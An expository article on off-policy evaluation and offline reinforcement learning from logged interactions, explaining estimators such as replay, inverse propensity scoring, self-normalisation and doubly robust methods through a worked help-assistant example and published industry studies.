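# Off-policy evaluation and offline reinforcement learning from logged human interactions

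## Logged interactions and the counterfactual question

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well one way of making decisions would perform, using records of decisions made another way. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same kind of records to train a new way of making decisions. Neither involves experimenting on people during the evaluation or training. Examples of such records are a search engine's log of the ads it showed and the clicks that followed, a hospital's files on treatments and recoveries, and a chatbot's past conversations. Statisticians, computer scientists and economists have each built up a literature on the problem, but Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2022), in *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, remark that statisticians and computer scientists often do not know each other's work. Computer scientists call a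 way of making decisions a policy, while medical statisticians may call it a treatment regime.

### The log record

A complete record of one decision has four parts. The context, $x$, is the information the service had when it chose, such as the question a person typed and the person's history. The action, $a$, is what the service did. The reward, $r$, is a number that scores the person's response, often 1 for a click or a recovery and 0 otherwise. The propensity, $p$, is the probability that the service would choose that action in that context. For *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2014) collected about 15 million such records in one week from a small fraction of a commercial search engine's users.

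*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) released a public log of this kind for research, from ZOZOTOWN, Japan's largest online fashion store. Each row contains coded features of the visitor (age, gender, past clicks), the item displayed and its position, whether the visitor clicked, and the probability that the store's software would display that item there.

A toy case is easier to calculate with. Suppose a company runs a help assistant that answers each question with either a short reply or a long one. Its software makes a random draw every time, short with probability 0.8 and long with probability 0.2, whatever the question is about. After 1,000 questions the log looks like this:

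| Reply | Propensity | Times sent | Satisfied customers | Probability under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 | 800 | 400 | 0.2 |
| Long | 0.2 | 200 | 140 | 0.8 |

With a reward of 1 for a satisfied customer and 0 for any other, the average reward in the log is 540/1,000, or 0.54. The company is considering reversing the proportions and sending long replies 80% of the time. What would the average reward have been if it had already been doing so?

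The log does not contain a direct answer because it is only partly labelled. It records how 800 customers responded to a short reply, but not how they would have responded to a long one. By contrast, an engineer with a new image classifier can run it over a collection of correctly labelled photographs and count the mistakes, because the correct label is there whichever label the classifier picks. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, call this replaying the data. It works when the engineer knows every step between the change and the final score. They point out that when the score depends on a person's response, the engineer lacks a full description of how that person responds.

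The gaps are much larger on a real service. ZOZOTOWN's broadest campaign displayed three of its 80 candidate items at a time, so each visit left the responses to the other 77 unknown. The gaps are also uneven because the old system showed some items more often than others, and as Saito and colleagues point out, the log over-represents those items.

Of the four parts of the record, the propensity is the most likely to be missing. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) reports that technology firms do not routinely record it. Computing it over a large catalogue takes a lot of computation, and the software often samples an item without calculating that item's probability. Chatbots are a partial exception. Many language-model services can return the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply, and these add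 up to the log-probability of the whole reply, though the corresponding probability is tiny. When doctors or support staff made the choices, they did not draw from a known distribution, so the analyst has to estimate the propensities.

Recorded propensities can also be wrong. The standard estimators divide by them, so if the system logs a true propensity of 0.02 as 0.01, that record's influence doubles. Li and colleagues describe checking propensities as one of the most critical steps in their work. One of their tests is to pick an action and score each record $1/p$ if the service took that action and $1/(1-p)$ if it took any other, where $p$ is the recorded probability of the picked action. The average score should be near 2. For long replies in the help assistant's log, the average is exactly $(200/0.2 + 800/0.8)/1{,}000 = 2$.

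### Policies and their value

A policy, $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability $\pi(a\mid x)$ of each action in each context. The logging policy, $\pi_0$, is the one, human or machine, that made the choices in the log, so that $p=\pi_0(a\mid x)$. The target policy is the new one under consideration. (Other authors write "behaviour policy" for the former and "evaluation policy" for the latter.) The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn if the service deployed it. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, write it as an expectation in three layers:

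$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D(\cdot\mid x,a)}\,[\,r\,]$$

Draw a context from the population of contexts, draw an action from the policy, draw a response from the way people respond to that action in that context, and average over many such draws. The service controls only the middle layer. For the help assistant the formula reduces to

$$V(\pi)=\pi(\text{short})\,q(\text{short})+\pi(\text{long})\,q(\text{long}),$$

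where $q$ is the average reward that a reply of that length would earn across all customers. The company picks the two probabilities. The two values of $q$ are facts about its customers, which it has to estimate.

This one-decision-at-a-time setting is called a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, whose player sees only the payout of the arm just pulled. Contexts arrive independently of one another, and the service's current action does not affect the next context. Yahoo's front page fits this setting reasonably well. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010), the actions are news articles and a click earns a reward of 1, so a policy's value is its click-through rate.

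A conversation fits badly, because each reply changes what the person says next. So does a course of treatment for a chronic illness. For these cases the usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the next context depends on the present context and action. (A conversation can satisfy this if the "context" includes everything said so far.) The unit of data becomes the trajectory, the whole sequence $\tau=(x_0,a_0,r_0,\dots,x_H,a_H,r_H)$, and the value becomes an expectation over trajectories. In essentially the form that Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*,

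$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big],$$

$$p_\pi(\tau)=d_0(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid x_t)\,D(r_t\mid x_t,a_t)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}T(x_{t+1}\mid x_t,a_t).$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of opening contexts, $T$ gives the probability of each next context, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The policy's probabilities apply at every step, so two policies that differ slightly at each step can produce very different conversations by the tenth step.

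### Live experiments and their cost

The direct way to find a policy's value is to run it. In an A/B test, the service assigns people at random to the existing policy or the new one and compares the average rewards. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from chance, so a difference in reward too large to be plausibly due to chance can be attributed to the policies.

Bottou and colleagues, who worked on ad placement for Microsoft's search engine Bing, explain why engineers wanted another method alongside these experiments. A test takes a lot of work because the team must fully build a change before trying it. Tests are also slow, and by their estimate a reliable decision takes "a couple months" of monitoring. Traffic limits how many tests a service can run, even when several tests overlap on the same users. Li and colleagues add that a failure does more harm in front of users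 than offline, and that the comparison is noisy because the two groups enter different queries.

Some of the limits on online experiments have eased. *Evaluating for the long term*, an account of industry practice from August 2026, reports that tests typically last from three days to three months, and that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. At Airbnb, a test of a new ranking model usually takes three weeks, according to *JourneyFormer* (2026). Traffic still severely limits experiments in marketplaces, where a clean comparison may require splitting both sides, for instance viewers and the creators whose work they see. Each such experiment needs a share of both populations for each of its two arms. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) calculates that a team with strict limits on the resulting losses can run only one or two at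 a time.

Experiments can also harm the people in them. In slides on experiments at Microsoft, Dmitriev (2016) reported that about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they targeted, a third made no significant difference, and a third made things significantly worse. That 33% success rate is the highest among the published estimates that Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. A worse drug dose does much more harm than a worse web page layout, and Uehara and colleagues list healthcare and education among the fields where experimenting may be risky or unethical.

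Firms that run 100,000 live tests a year can evidently afford them, so cost alone is a weak argument for off-policy evaluation at those firms. The case for it is much stronger where a mistake can injure someone, where the outcome takes months to appear, or where a service has few users. It is also strong in the early stages of design, even at the largest firms, because a training algorithm may compare thousands of slightly different policies. No one can run a live test for each, but one log can be used to evaluate them all.

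### What the log is for

Bottou and colleagues distinguish between how a system will perform if engineers replace model M with model M\* and how it would have performed if they had already made the replacement when the data were collected. Logged data can address only the second question, which is counterfactual because the replacement had not been made. The usual method is importance weighting, which gives each logged reward more weight the more likely the target policy is to choose that action relative to the logging policy. Using the result to predict future performance also requires assuming that future customers will resemble past ones.

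Evaluation estimates the value $V(\pi)$ of a given target policy, while learning searches a class of policies for one with a high value. Learning is harder to do safely, because a search over many noisy estimates tends to select policies whose estimates are too high. The term "off-policy" can mislead because, as Levine and colleagues explain, what reinforcement learning researchers call off-policy learning usually still involves collecting new data with each version of the policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the data set is fixed from the start, and the policy does not interact with people until training is over.

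Estimating a policy's value is also different from measuring how well a model predicts on held-out data, the usual test in machine learning. Suppose long replies satisfy 70% of customers and short ones 50%, and a model predicts 50% for both. The model's average error is 4 percentage points over the replies in the log, but 16 over the replies the new policy would send. The error on held-out data is small because most of the logged replies are short.

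More accurate predictions can lead to worse decisions. Bing scored each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by a predicted click probability, and an ad needed a minimum score to appear in the prominent space above the search results. Bottou and colleagues considered a new model that also used the attractiveness of the top ad to predict clicks on the second. From Bing's confounded click data, they judged that the new model would probably be more accurate and would predict lower click probabilities for second ads on commercial searches. More of those ads would then miss the minimum and move to the sidebar, where fewer people notice them, probably causing a net loss of clicks and revenue that the accuracy figures would not show. They reached this conclusion by reasoning rather than a live test, and they note that adjusting the minimum might make up the loss.

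### Four assumptions

Standard estimates from a log depend on four assumptions. These assumptions use $r(a)$, the reward that would follow if the service took action $a$. Each person has one such reward for every possible action, but the log contains only the reward for the action taken.

Coverage means that, in every context, the logging policy could take any action the target policy might take: if $\pi(a\mid x)>0$ then $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$. The help assistant meets this condition because it sent long replies to all kinds of questions. If it had always answered billing questions briefly, the 200 long replies would contain no evidence about long answers to billing questions.

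The second assumption is that there are no confounders, meaning facts missing from the log that influenced both the action and the outcome. Formally, the rewards $r(a)$ are independent of the action chosen, given $x$. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) states that in medicine this requires the data to capture all the information clinicians use in deciding on treatment. This is a demanding requirement for a hospital database. When software draws the action at random with probabilities that depend only on the logged context, the assumption holds by construction, as Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. If support staff had instead chosen the length of each reply, and had written long replies to customers who seemed patient, some of the 70% satisfaction with long replies would be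 due to the customers' patience.

People must also respond to the same action in the same way under the new policy as they did in the log. Dudík and colleagues assume that the distribution of rewards for a given context and action does not change over time. But tastes can change, and the same label can come to cover different actions. "Long reply" covers many different texts, and if the company switches to a new language model, next month's long replies may be very unlike the 200 in the log. Customers might also like an occasional long reply but tire of getting one nearly every time.

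Finally, one person's treatment must not affect another person's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Douglas and colleagues find the assumption of no interference reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot and no contact between users, but doubtful for social platforms. A customer who posts the assistant's long reply on a forum, for example, may spare others the need to ask. Random assignment does not prevent interference, so an ordinary A/B test can suffer from it too. Bottou and colleagues use a broader version, the isolation assumption, which also rules out effects on the same person's later visits. They accept that it is only partly true. An ad engine can raise this week's revenue in ways that annoy users and overcharge advertisers, who then gradually leave over the following weeks. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend tracking other measures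 alongside revenue, such as human judges' ratings of how relevant the ads are.

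## Estimating a new policy's value from single logged decisions

The average reward of 0.54 in the help assistant's log estimates the value of the old policy, which sent four short replies for every long one. The company wants to estimate the value of a policy that sends four long replies for every short one. It can discard records to get the right mix, give some records more weight than others, or fit a model to predict the responses missing from the log. The standard estimators use one or more of these methods.

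### Replay

In replay, the analyst goes through the log record by record and draws an action from the new policy for each context. If the draw matches the logged action, the record stays. Otherwise the analyst discards it, because the log does not contain the response to the other action. The estimate is the average reward over the records that stay:

$$\hat V_{\text{replay}}=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i'=a_i]\,r_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i'=a_i]},\qquad a_i'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i).$$

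If the logging policy chose uniformly at random among $K$ actions, we can evaluate a new policy by replaying the log and keeping only the records where the new policy picks the logged action. Each of its choices has a $1/K$ chance of matching, so the kept records are a fair sample of what a live run would have produced. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) proves this both for fixed policies and for algorithms that learn as they run. For a fixed policy, the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{K/L}$, where $L$ is the number of logged records. The estimate for a learning algorithm can be less stable. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0, and an algorithm flips a coin to choose one of them for good. Its expected reward is 0.5, but a single replay gives 0 or 1 however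 long the log is.

The help assistant's log is not uniform, so simple matching gives the wrong average. About 160 of the 800 short replies would match, and 160 of the 200 long ones. Short replies would then make up half of the remaining records instead of a fifth, and the average would be 0.60. Keeping records with a probability proportional to their importance weight corrects this. Here, that means keeping all 200 long replies and one in 16 of the short ones. The average is then $(25+140)/250=0.66$, but the method discards three quarters of the log.

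Li and colleagues tested replay on the news panel of Yahoo's front page. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed one group of visitors articles picked at random from a pool of about 20, which produced about 40 million records. Over the same days, a second group saw whichever article had the highest estimated click-through rate, with the estimates updated every five minutes. Li and colleagues replayed the second group's sequence of articles on the random log and compared the resulting click-through rates with the rates that group actually produced.

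Repeated views could have biased the comparison. A winning article usually stayed up for a while, so visitors in the live group saw it repeatedly, and people may be less likely to click on an article they have already passed over. Visitors in the random group mostly saw a different article each time. The researchers therefore counted consecutive views of the same article by the same person as one view. With that correction, the offline and live click rates were very close, both for individual articles with more than 20,000 live views and for the whole policy on each day.

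A second comparison tested three algorithms that learned as they ran. One showed everyone the most popular article, another showed the most popular article within each of 18 age and gender groups, and the third predicted clicks from each visitor's features. Live rates were harder to interpret here because business rules, which the log did not record, sometimes forced an article onto the page. Li and colleagues therefore divided each algorithm's offline rate by its live rate for each day and checked whether these ratios agreed between algorithms. A regression relating the daily ratios had a slope of 1.019 for the two popularity algorithms over 16 days, and 1.113 for the overall-popularity and feature-based algorithms over 18 days.

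These slopes show how evenly the gap between offline and live results affected two algorithms, but they do not directly compare offline click rates with live ones. The first slope suggests that the gap affected both almost equally. The second allows for a discrepancy of about a tenth, so a replay lead of a few percent for the feature-based algorithm would be weak evidence that it would do better live.

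Replay uses only $1/K$ of a uniformly random log, or about 5% with 20 articles. It is still useful for studying learning algorithms, whose choices depend on everything they have seen. Reweighting a whole learning run instead means multiplying the weights of all its $T$ steps, and Dudík and colleagues point out that with uniform logging the product can reach $K^T$. With 20 articles, that is about ten trillion after ten visits. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) therefore uses replay to measure how fast an algorithm learns, and other estimators to measure the value of a fixed policy.

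### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring keeps every record. It multiplies each reward by an importance weight $w_i$, the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by that action's propensity, and averages the results:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i.$$

Short replies get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and long ones a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the estimate for the help assistant is

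$$\frac{0.25\times 400+4\times 140}{1{,}000}=0.66,$$

which is 12 percentage points above the old policy's average.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many hypothetical logs equals the true value. To see why, take one context $x$ and let $q(x,a)$ be the average reward of action $a$ in that context. The logging policy picks each action with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so the expected weighted reward is

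$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,q(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a).$$

The propensities cancel, leaving the new policy's average reward in that context, and averaging over contexts gives $V(\pi)$. The proof requires coverage, meaning that the logging policy must have a nonzero probability of taking any action the new policy would take. Otherwise, the sum on the left has no term for that action.

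An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth. In the help assistant's log, the 140 satisfied customers who got long replies contribute 560 of the 660 points in the numerator. The standard error is 0.043, about what a live test of the new policy on 120 customers would give. Rare actions can cause much larger errors. If the new policy is certain to take an action that had a propensity of 0.0001, one such record with a reward of 1 adds 10 to an estimate that should lie between 0 and 1. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) notes that the variance has no upper bound when propensities can be close to zero.

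### Capping and self-normalising the weights

A common response is to cap the weights, replacing any weight above a chosen limit $M$ with $M$ itself:

$$\hat V_{\text{cap}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(w_i,M)\,r_i.$$

Capping adds some bias but reduces variance. When rewards are never negative, the bias is downward, because capping can only reduce a record's contribution. With a cap of 3, the standard error for the help assistant falls from 0.043 to 0.032, but the estimate falls to 0.52. That is below the old policy's 0.54, so the company would reject a policy that is probably much better. A cap adds less bias when only a few extreme records exceed it.

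Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weights average 1 in expectation, by the same cancellation as in the proof above, but their average in a particular log may differ. Suppose the assistant had sent 220 long replies and 780 short ones, with the same satisfaction rates. The average weight would be 1.075, and inverse propensity scoring would give 0.71, which is higher than the satisfaction rate for replies of either length. The self-normalised estimate divides this by the average weight, which brings it back to 0.66. In a log with the original proportions, the two estimates are equal, but the self-normalised one has a smaller standard error, 0.026.

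Self-normalisation introduces a bias that is noticeable in small samples and vanishes in large ones. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate equals the logged reward, whatever the new policy is. Self-normalisation can also conceal missing coverage. If the company planned to send a video 90% of the time and a long reply 10% of the time, and the log contained no videos, the estimate would be 0.70, the satisfaction rate for long replies. The average weight of 0.1 would be the only warning. As *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes, this is dangerous when an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimate, because the algorithm can raise the estimate by moving probability away from the logged actions, which shrinks the denominator.

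Another way to reduce variance is to subtract a constant baseline $\beta$ from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards:

$$\hat V_{\beta}=\beta+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(r_i-\beta).$$

For any fixed $\beta$ this is unbiased because the expected weight is 1. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that self-normalisation is equivalent in large samples to setting $\beta=V(\pi)$. The best choice is $\beta^*=\mathrm{Cov}(w,wr)/\mathrm{Var}(w)$, which therefore does at least as well as self-normalisation in large samples. The gain depends on the log. For the help assistant, $\beta^*$ is 0.71 and the standard error falls only from 0.0263 to 0.0262. Jeunen and Gupta expect larger gains when the two policies differ a lot, but still regard self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small samples.

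*Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on ZOZOTOWN's logs in which the average relative error was 12.8% for inverse propensity scoring, 11.1% for self-normalisation and 10.8% for the optimal baseline. The reported standard deviations for the last two were almost 4 percentage points, so this test gives little evidence that one is more accurate than the other.

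### The direct method

The direct method does without weights. The analyst fits a reward model $\hat q(x,a)$ to the log and averages its predictions over the actions that the new policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a).$$

This method needs no propensities, and its estimate usually varies little from one log to another because no large weights multiply the rewards. But errors in the model can bias the estimate. The earlier model that wrongly predicts 50% satisfaction for both lengths of reply gives a value of 0.50, which is 16 points below the weighted estimate and wrongly puts the new policy below 0.54. A longer log would not help if the model cannot distinguish the two lengths. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) traces this kind of error to the usual practice of fitting the model without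 reference to the new policy.

### The doubly robust estimator

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the logged rewards to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

With the wrong model, the estimate starts at 0.50. The model correctly predicts 400 satisfied customers among the 800 who got short replies, so this group adds no correction. It predicts 100 among the 200 who got long replies, but 140 were satisfied. Each of the 40 extra satisfied customers has a weight of 4, so together they add 160/1,000 = 0.16 and bring the estimate to 0.66.

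Now suppose the model is right (50% and 70%) but the logged propensity is wrongly 0.5 for every reply. The weights become 0.4 and 1.6, and inverse propensity scoring gives 0.38. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.66 because the model's errors add up to zero for each length of reply, and replies of the same length have the same weight, so the weighted errors also add up to zero.

The general argument takes one line. Let $\hat p$ be the propensity that the analyst uses, which may differ from the true $\pi_0$. In a given context, the expected value of the estimate is

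$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\Big[q(x,a)+\Big(1-\frac{\pi_0(a\mid x)}{\hat p(a\mid x)}\Big)\big(\hat q(x,a)-q(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

The bias is the product of two errors, $1-\pi_0/\hat p$ and $\hat q-q$. The first is zero if the propensities are right and the second is zero if the reward model is right, so either is enough to remove the bias. When both are slightly wrong, the product is smaller than either error. For example, two errors of 10% leave about 1%. With the 50% model and the wrong propensities, the help assistant's estimate is 0.56, which is closer to 0.66 than the estimates from the direct method or inverse propensity scoring. But large errors in the propensities can increase the bias. If $\hat p$ is a third of the true propensity, the first factor is −2, so the doubly robust estimate has twice the direct method's bias in the opposite direction.

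Even when the propensities are exact, a reward model can reduce the variance, because the weights multiply the model's errors instead of the full rewards. Although the 50% model is wrong, it lowers the standard error for the help assistant from 0.043 to 0.028. Gupta and colleagues note that this improvement isn't guaranteed. If 2% of people click and a model predicts 10%, subtracting its predictions adds more noise than it removes.

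The argument also assumes that the analyst fitted the reward model to separate data. A model that has partly memorised the log makes small errors on it, so the correction is too small. The usual solution is cross-fitting. *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) splits the log into three parts, fits the model on two, and computes the estimate on the third. It repeats this until each part has been held out once, then averages the three estimates.

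Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification data sets, where the true value is available. They trained a classifier on half of each data set and treated it as the new policy, with its error rate on the other half as the value to estimate. They then hid the labels in that second half, drew one class at random for each example and revealed only whether it was correct. After 500 repetitions, the bias of inverse propensity scoring and of the doubly robust estimator was at most 0.007 on any data set. The direct method, with a linear model, had a bias between 0.063 and 0.281. The root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance, was as follows on four of the nine:

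| Data set | Examples | Inverse propensity | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoli | 336 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| Vehicle | 846 | 0.062 | 0.281 | 0.058 |
| Pendigits | 10,992 | 0.015 | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| Letter | 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.213 | 0.030 |

The doubly robust estimator was best or tied for best on eight of the nine data sets. On the two smallest, the direct method beat inverse propensity scoring despite its bias. The conditions favoured weighting because the propensities were exact and every action was equally likely.

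The same researchers also had records of visits to an internet portal from about 3.9 million browsers, which averaged 23.8 visits each. They drew deliberately unrepresentative samples and tried to estimate that average from them. The doubly robust estimator's error was 13.6% lower on average than that of inverse propensity scoring because its variance was lower.

A harder test used 1.2 million real search-engine records from July 2011. The action was the type of result in first place (a web link, news or a film), and the reward was 1 for a click on that result, −1 for a click further down and 0 otherwise. Dudík and colleagues estimated the value of the logging policy itself, so they could compare each estimate with the policy's actual average reward. Inverse propensity scoring gave 0.995 times the actual average, the doubly robust estimator 0.974 times and the direct method 1.213 times. The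 direct method was consistently about a fifth too high, with a spread of 0.010 across ten subsets of the data, against about 0.04 for the other two. The researchers attributed the doubly robust estimator's slight underestimate to imperfectly recorded propensities. Its variance was little better than that of inverse propensity scoring, presumably because the reward model was poor.

### Choosing an estimator

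Held-out data cannot directly show which estimator is most accurate, because the true value $V(\pi)$ is unknown. Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, observe that estimating an estimator's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem.

Su and colleagues' method, SLOPE, needs only estimates of variance. The analyst orders the candidates from least biased and noisiest to most biased and steadiest, such as by using ever lower caps. The analyst then gives each estimate an interval that extends twice its margin for chance error on either side, and picks the last candidate whose interval still shares a common point with all the earlier ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement beyond that candidate, so the later ones are probably biased. Su and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of the chosen estimate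 is within a constant factor of the best available error bound.

That constant is at least 12, and SLOPE can choose badly on a small log. Suppose the company compares an uncapped estimate with estimates capped at 3 and 2, and allows two standard errors for chance. The intervals are 0.49 to 0.83, 0.39 to 0.65, and 0.30 to 0.46, respectively. The first overlaps the second but not the third, so SLOPE picks the cap of 3, which gives the misleading estimate of 0.52. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the first two intervals would not overlap, and SLOPE would choose the uncapped estimate.

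SLOPE also requires the candidate estimators to be ordered by increasing bias, which is hard to do for, say, a direct method and a capped estimator. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2024) argues that cross-validation can choose among candidates, although Su and colleagues had argued that it fails because there is no unbiased, low-variance estimate to test them against. The method splits the log at random many times, computes each candidate on one part and an unbiased estimate, such as inverse propensity scoring, on the other, and chooses the candidate with the smallest average squared difference from the unbiased estimate. That estimate is noisy, but so are individual labels in ordinary cross-validation. On nine real data sets, the method was more accurate than earlier selection methods. Repeated splitting cannot remove the error that comes from the log itself,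 so the unbiased estimate is least reliable when a few heavily weighted records dominate.

Other researchers combine estimators instead of choosing one. Jeunen (2025), in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*, borrows a formula from meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of separate studies. If $\hat\mu$ is the list of estimates, $\Sigma$ the matrix of their variances and covariances, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones, the combined estimate is

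$$\hat V=\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

This average has the lowest variance of any weighted average of unbiased estimates. Jeunen combined self-normalised, baseline-corrected and doubly robust estimates on ZOZOTOWN's men's campaign. The resulting confidence interval was 47% as wide as that of the best single estimator, which would need more than four times as much data to match it. The improvements on the store's other campaigns were smaller. In simulations that included a slightly biased direct method, the combination usually still did well, but its confidence intervals were too narrow at around a million records. By then the direct method's variance was tiny, so the formula gave it a large weight, and its bias had become the main source of error.

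*OPERA* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) tries to account for bias as well. It recomputes every estimator on many random resamples of the log, uses the results to approximate each one's mean squared error, and chooses the weights that minimise the combination's error. The weights must sum to 1 but can be negative, so similar biases in two estimators can cancel out. In a simulator of sepsis treatment, OPERA's error was about 10% below that of the best single estimator in one setting and 1% to 2% below in the other three. On very small bandit logs, it did worse than methods that select one estimator.

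OPERA's resampling step can greatly underestimate an estimator's error. In one sepsis setting with 200 patient records, the true mean squared error of importance weighting was 0.3445, but resampling estimated it at 0.0056, about 60 times too low. Resampling compares an estimator with its own result on the full log, so an estimator that is wrong in the same way every time appears accurate. The model that predicts 50% for every reply would return 0.50 on every resample, so OPERA would give it all the weight.

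## When the log rarely shows what the new policy would do

The help assistant's log contains 200 long replies, which is enough for a fair estimate of a policy that mostly sends long ones. Many logs contain less data on the actions a new policy would take. A shop with thousands of products shows most of them to hardly anyone, and a system that always picks its top-scoring item never shows the others. The estimate is biased when the new policy takes actions that the logging policy never could, and it has high variance when the new policy takes actions that the logging policy rarely took. More data from the same logging policy reduces the variance but not the bias.

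### Actions the log never contains

Let $U(x)$ be the set of actions with $\pi_0(a\mid x)=0$, the unsupported actions in context $x$. If the target policy might take any of them, inverse propensity scoring is biased. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the bias is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a\mid x)\,q(x,a).$$

In effect, the estimator treats every unsupported action as earning a reward of zero. The earlier plan sends a video 90% of the time and a long reply 10% of the time, but the log contains no videos, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The true value is 0.07 plus 0.9 times the share of customers a video would satisfy, so it could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.97. Adding more records without videos would not narrow that range.

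Assuming zero reward for unsupported actions is cautious only when zero is the lowest possible reward. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the same assumption gives those actions the best possible reward. In an example from Sachdeva and colleagues, a policy with a true value of −0.7 that takes unsupported actions at least 60% of the time can look as good as one with a true value of −0.1, even with unlimited data.

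An average importance weight well below 1 can be a sign that the target policy takes actions the logging policy never would. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the expected average is 1 minus the probability that the target policy takes an unsupported action, which is why it was 0.1 for the video plan. In a short log, the average can also be low because an action is merely rare. Suppose the target policy takes an action half the time and the logging policy took it with probability 0.0001. A log of 1,000 records has a 90% chance of not containing that action, in which case the average weight will be about 0.5. The analyst could learn that the action was possible only from a longer log or from the recorded propensities of every action.

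### Effective sample size

The effective sample size measures how much information is left when a few records have large weights. It is the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted log. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares the variance of a self-normalised estimate with that of direct sampling, which here means a live test of the new policy. In a long log, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is approximately

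$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^2\,(r_i-V)^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

If the squared deviations $(r_i-V)^2$ are unrelated to the weights, the analyst can replace them all with $\sigma^2$, the variance of rewards under the new policy. A live test on $m$ people would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal cancels $\sigma^2$ and gives

$$m=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

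In the help assistant's log, 800 records have a weight of 0.25 and 200 have a weight of 4. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. A live test on 308 customers would have a standard error of 0.027, close to the 0.026 of the self-normalised estimate. The previous section's equivalent of 120 customers was for inverse propensity scoring without normalisation, which is noisier. In a conversation, the weights multiply from turn to turn, so the effective sample size can fall much faster.

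The formula for effective sample size uses only the weights of logged records, so it cannot detect missing actions. Under the video plan, each of the 200 long replies has a weight of 0.5 and every short reply has a weight of 0. The effective sample size is 200, which looks adequate even though the policy's main action is absent from the log. The analyst therefore also needs to check the average weight.

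### Restricting the policy or filling in rewards

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn from a log with unsupported actions. The simplest is to forbid those actions and rescale the probabilities of the rest. This turns the video plan into a policy of always sending long replies. The estimate of 0.70 is correct for that policy, but the company did not propose it. The service must also compute the old policy's probabilities every time the new one acts, and after several rounds of retraining, those of every earlier policy.

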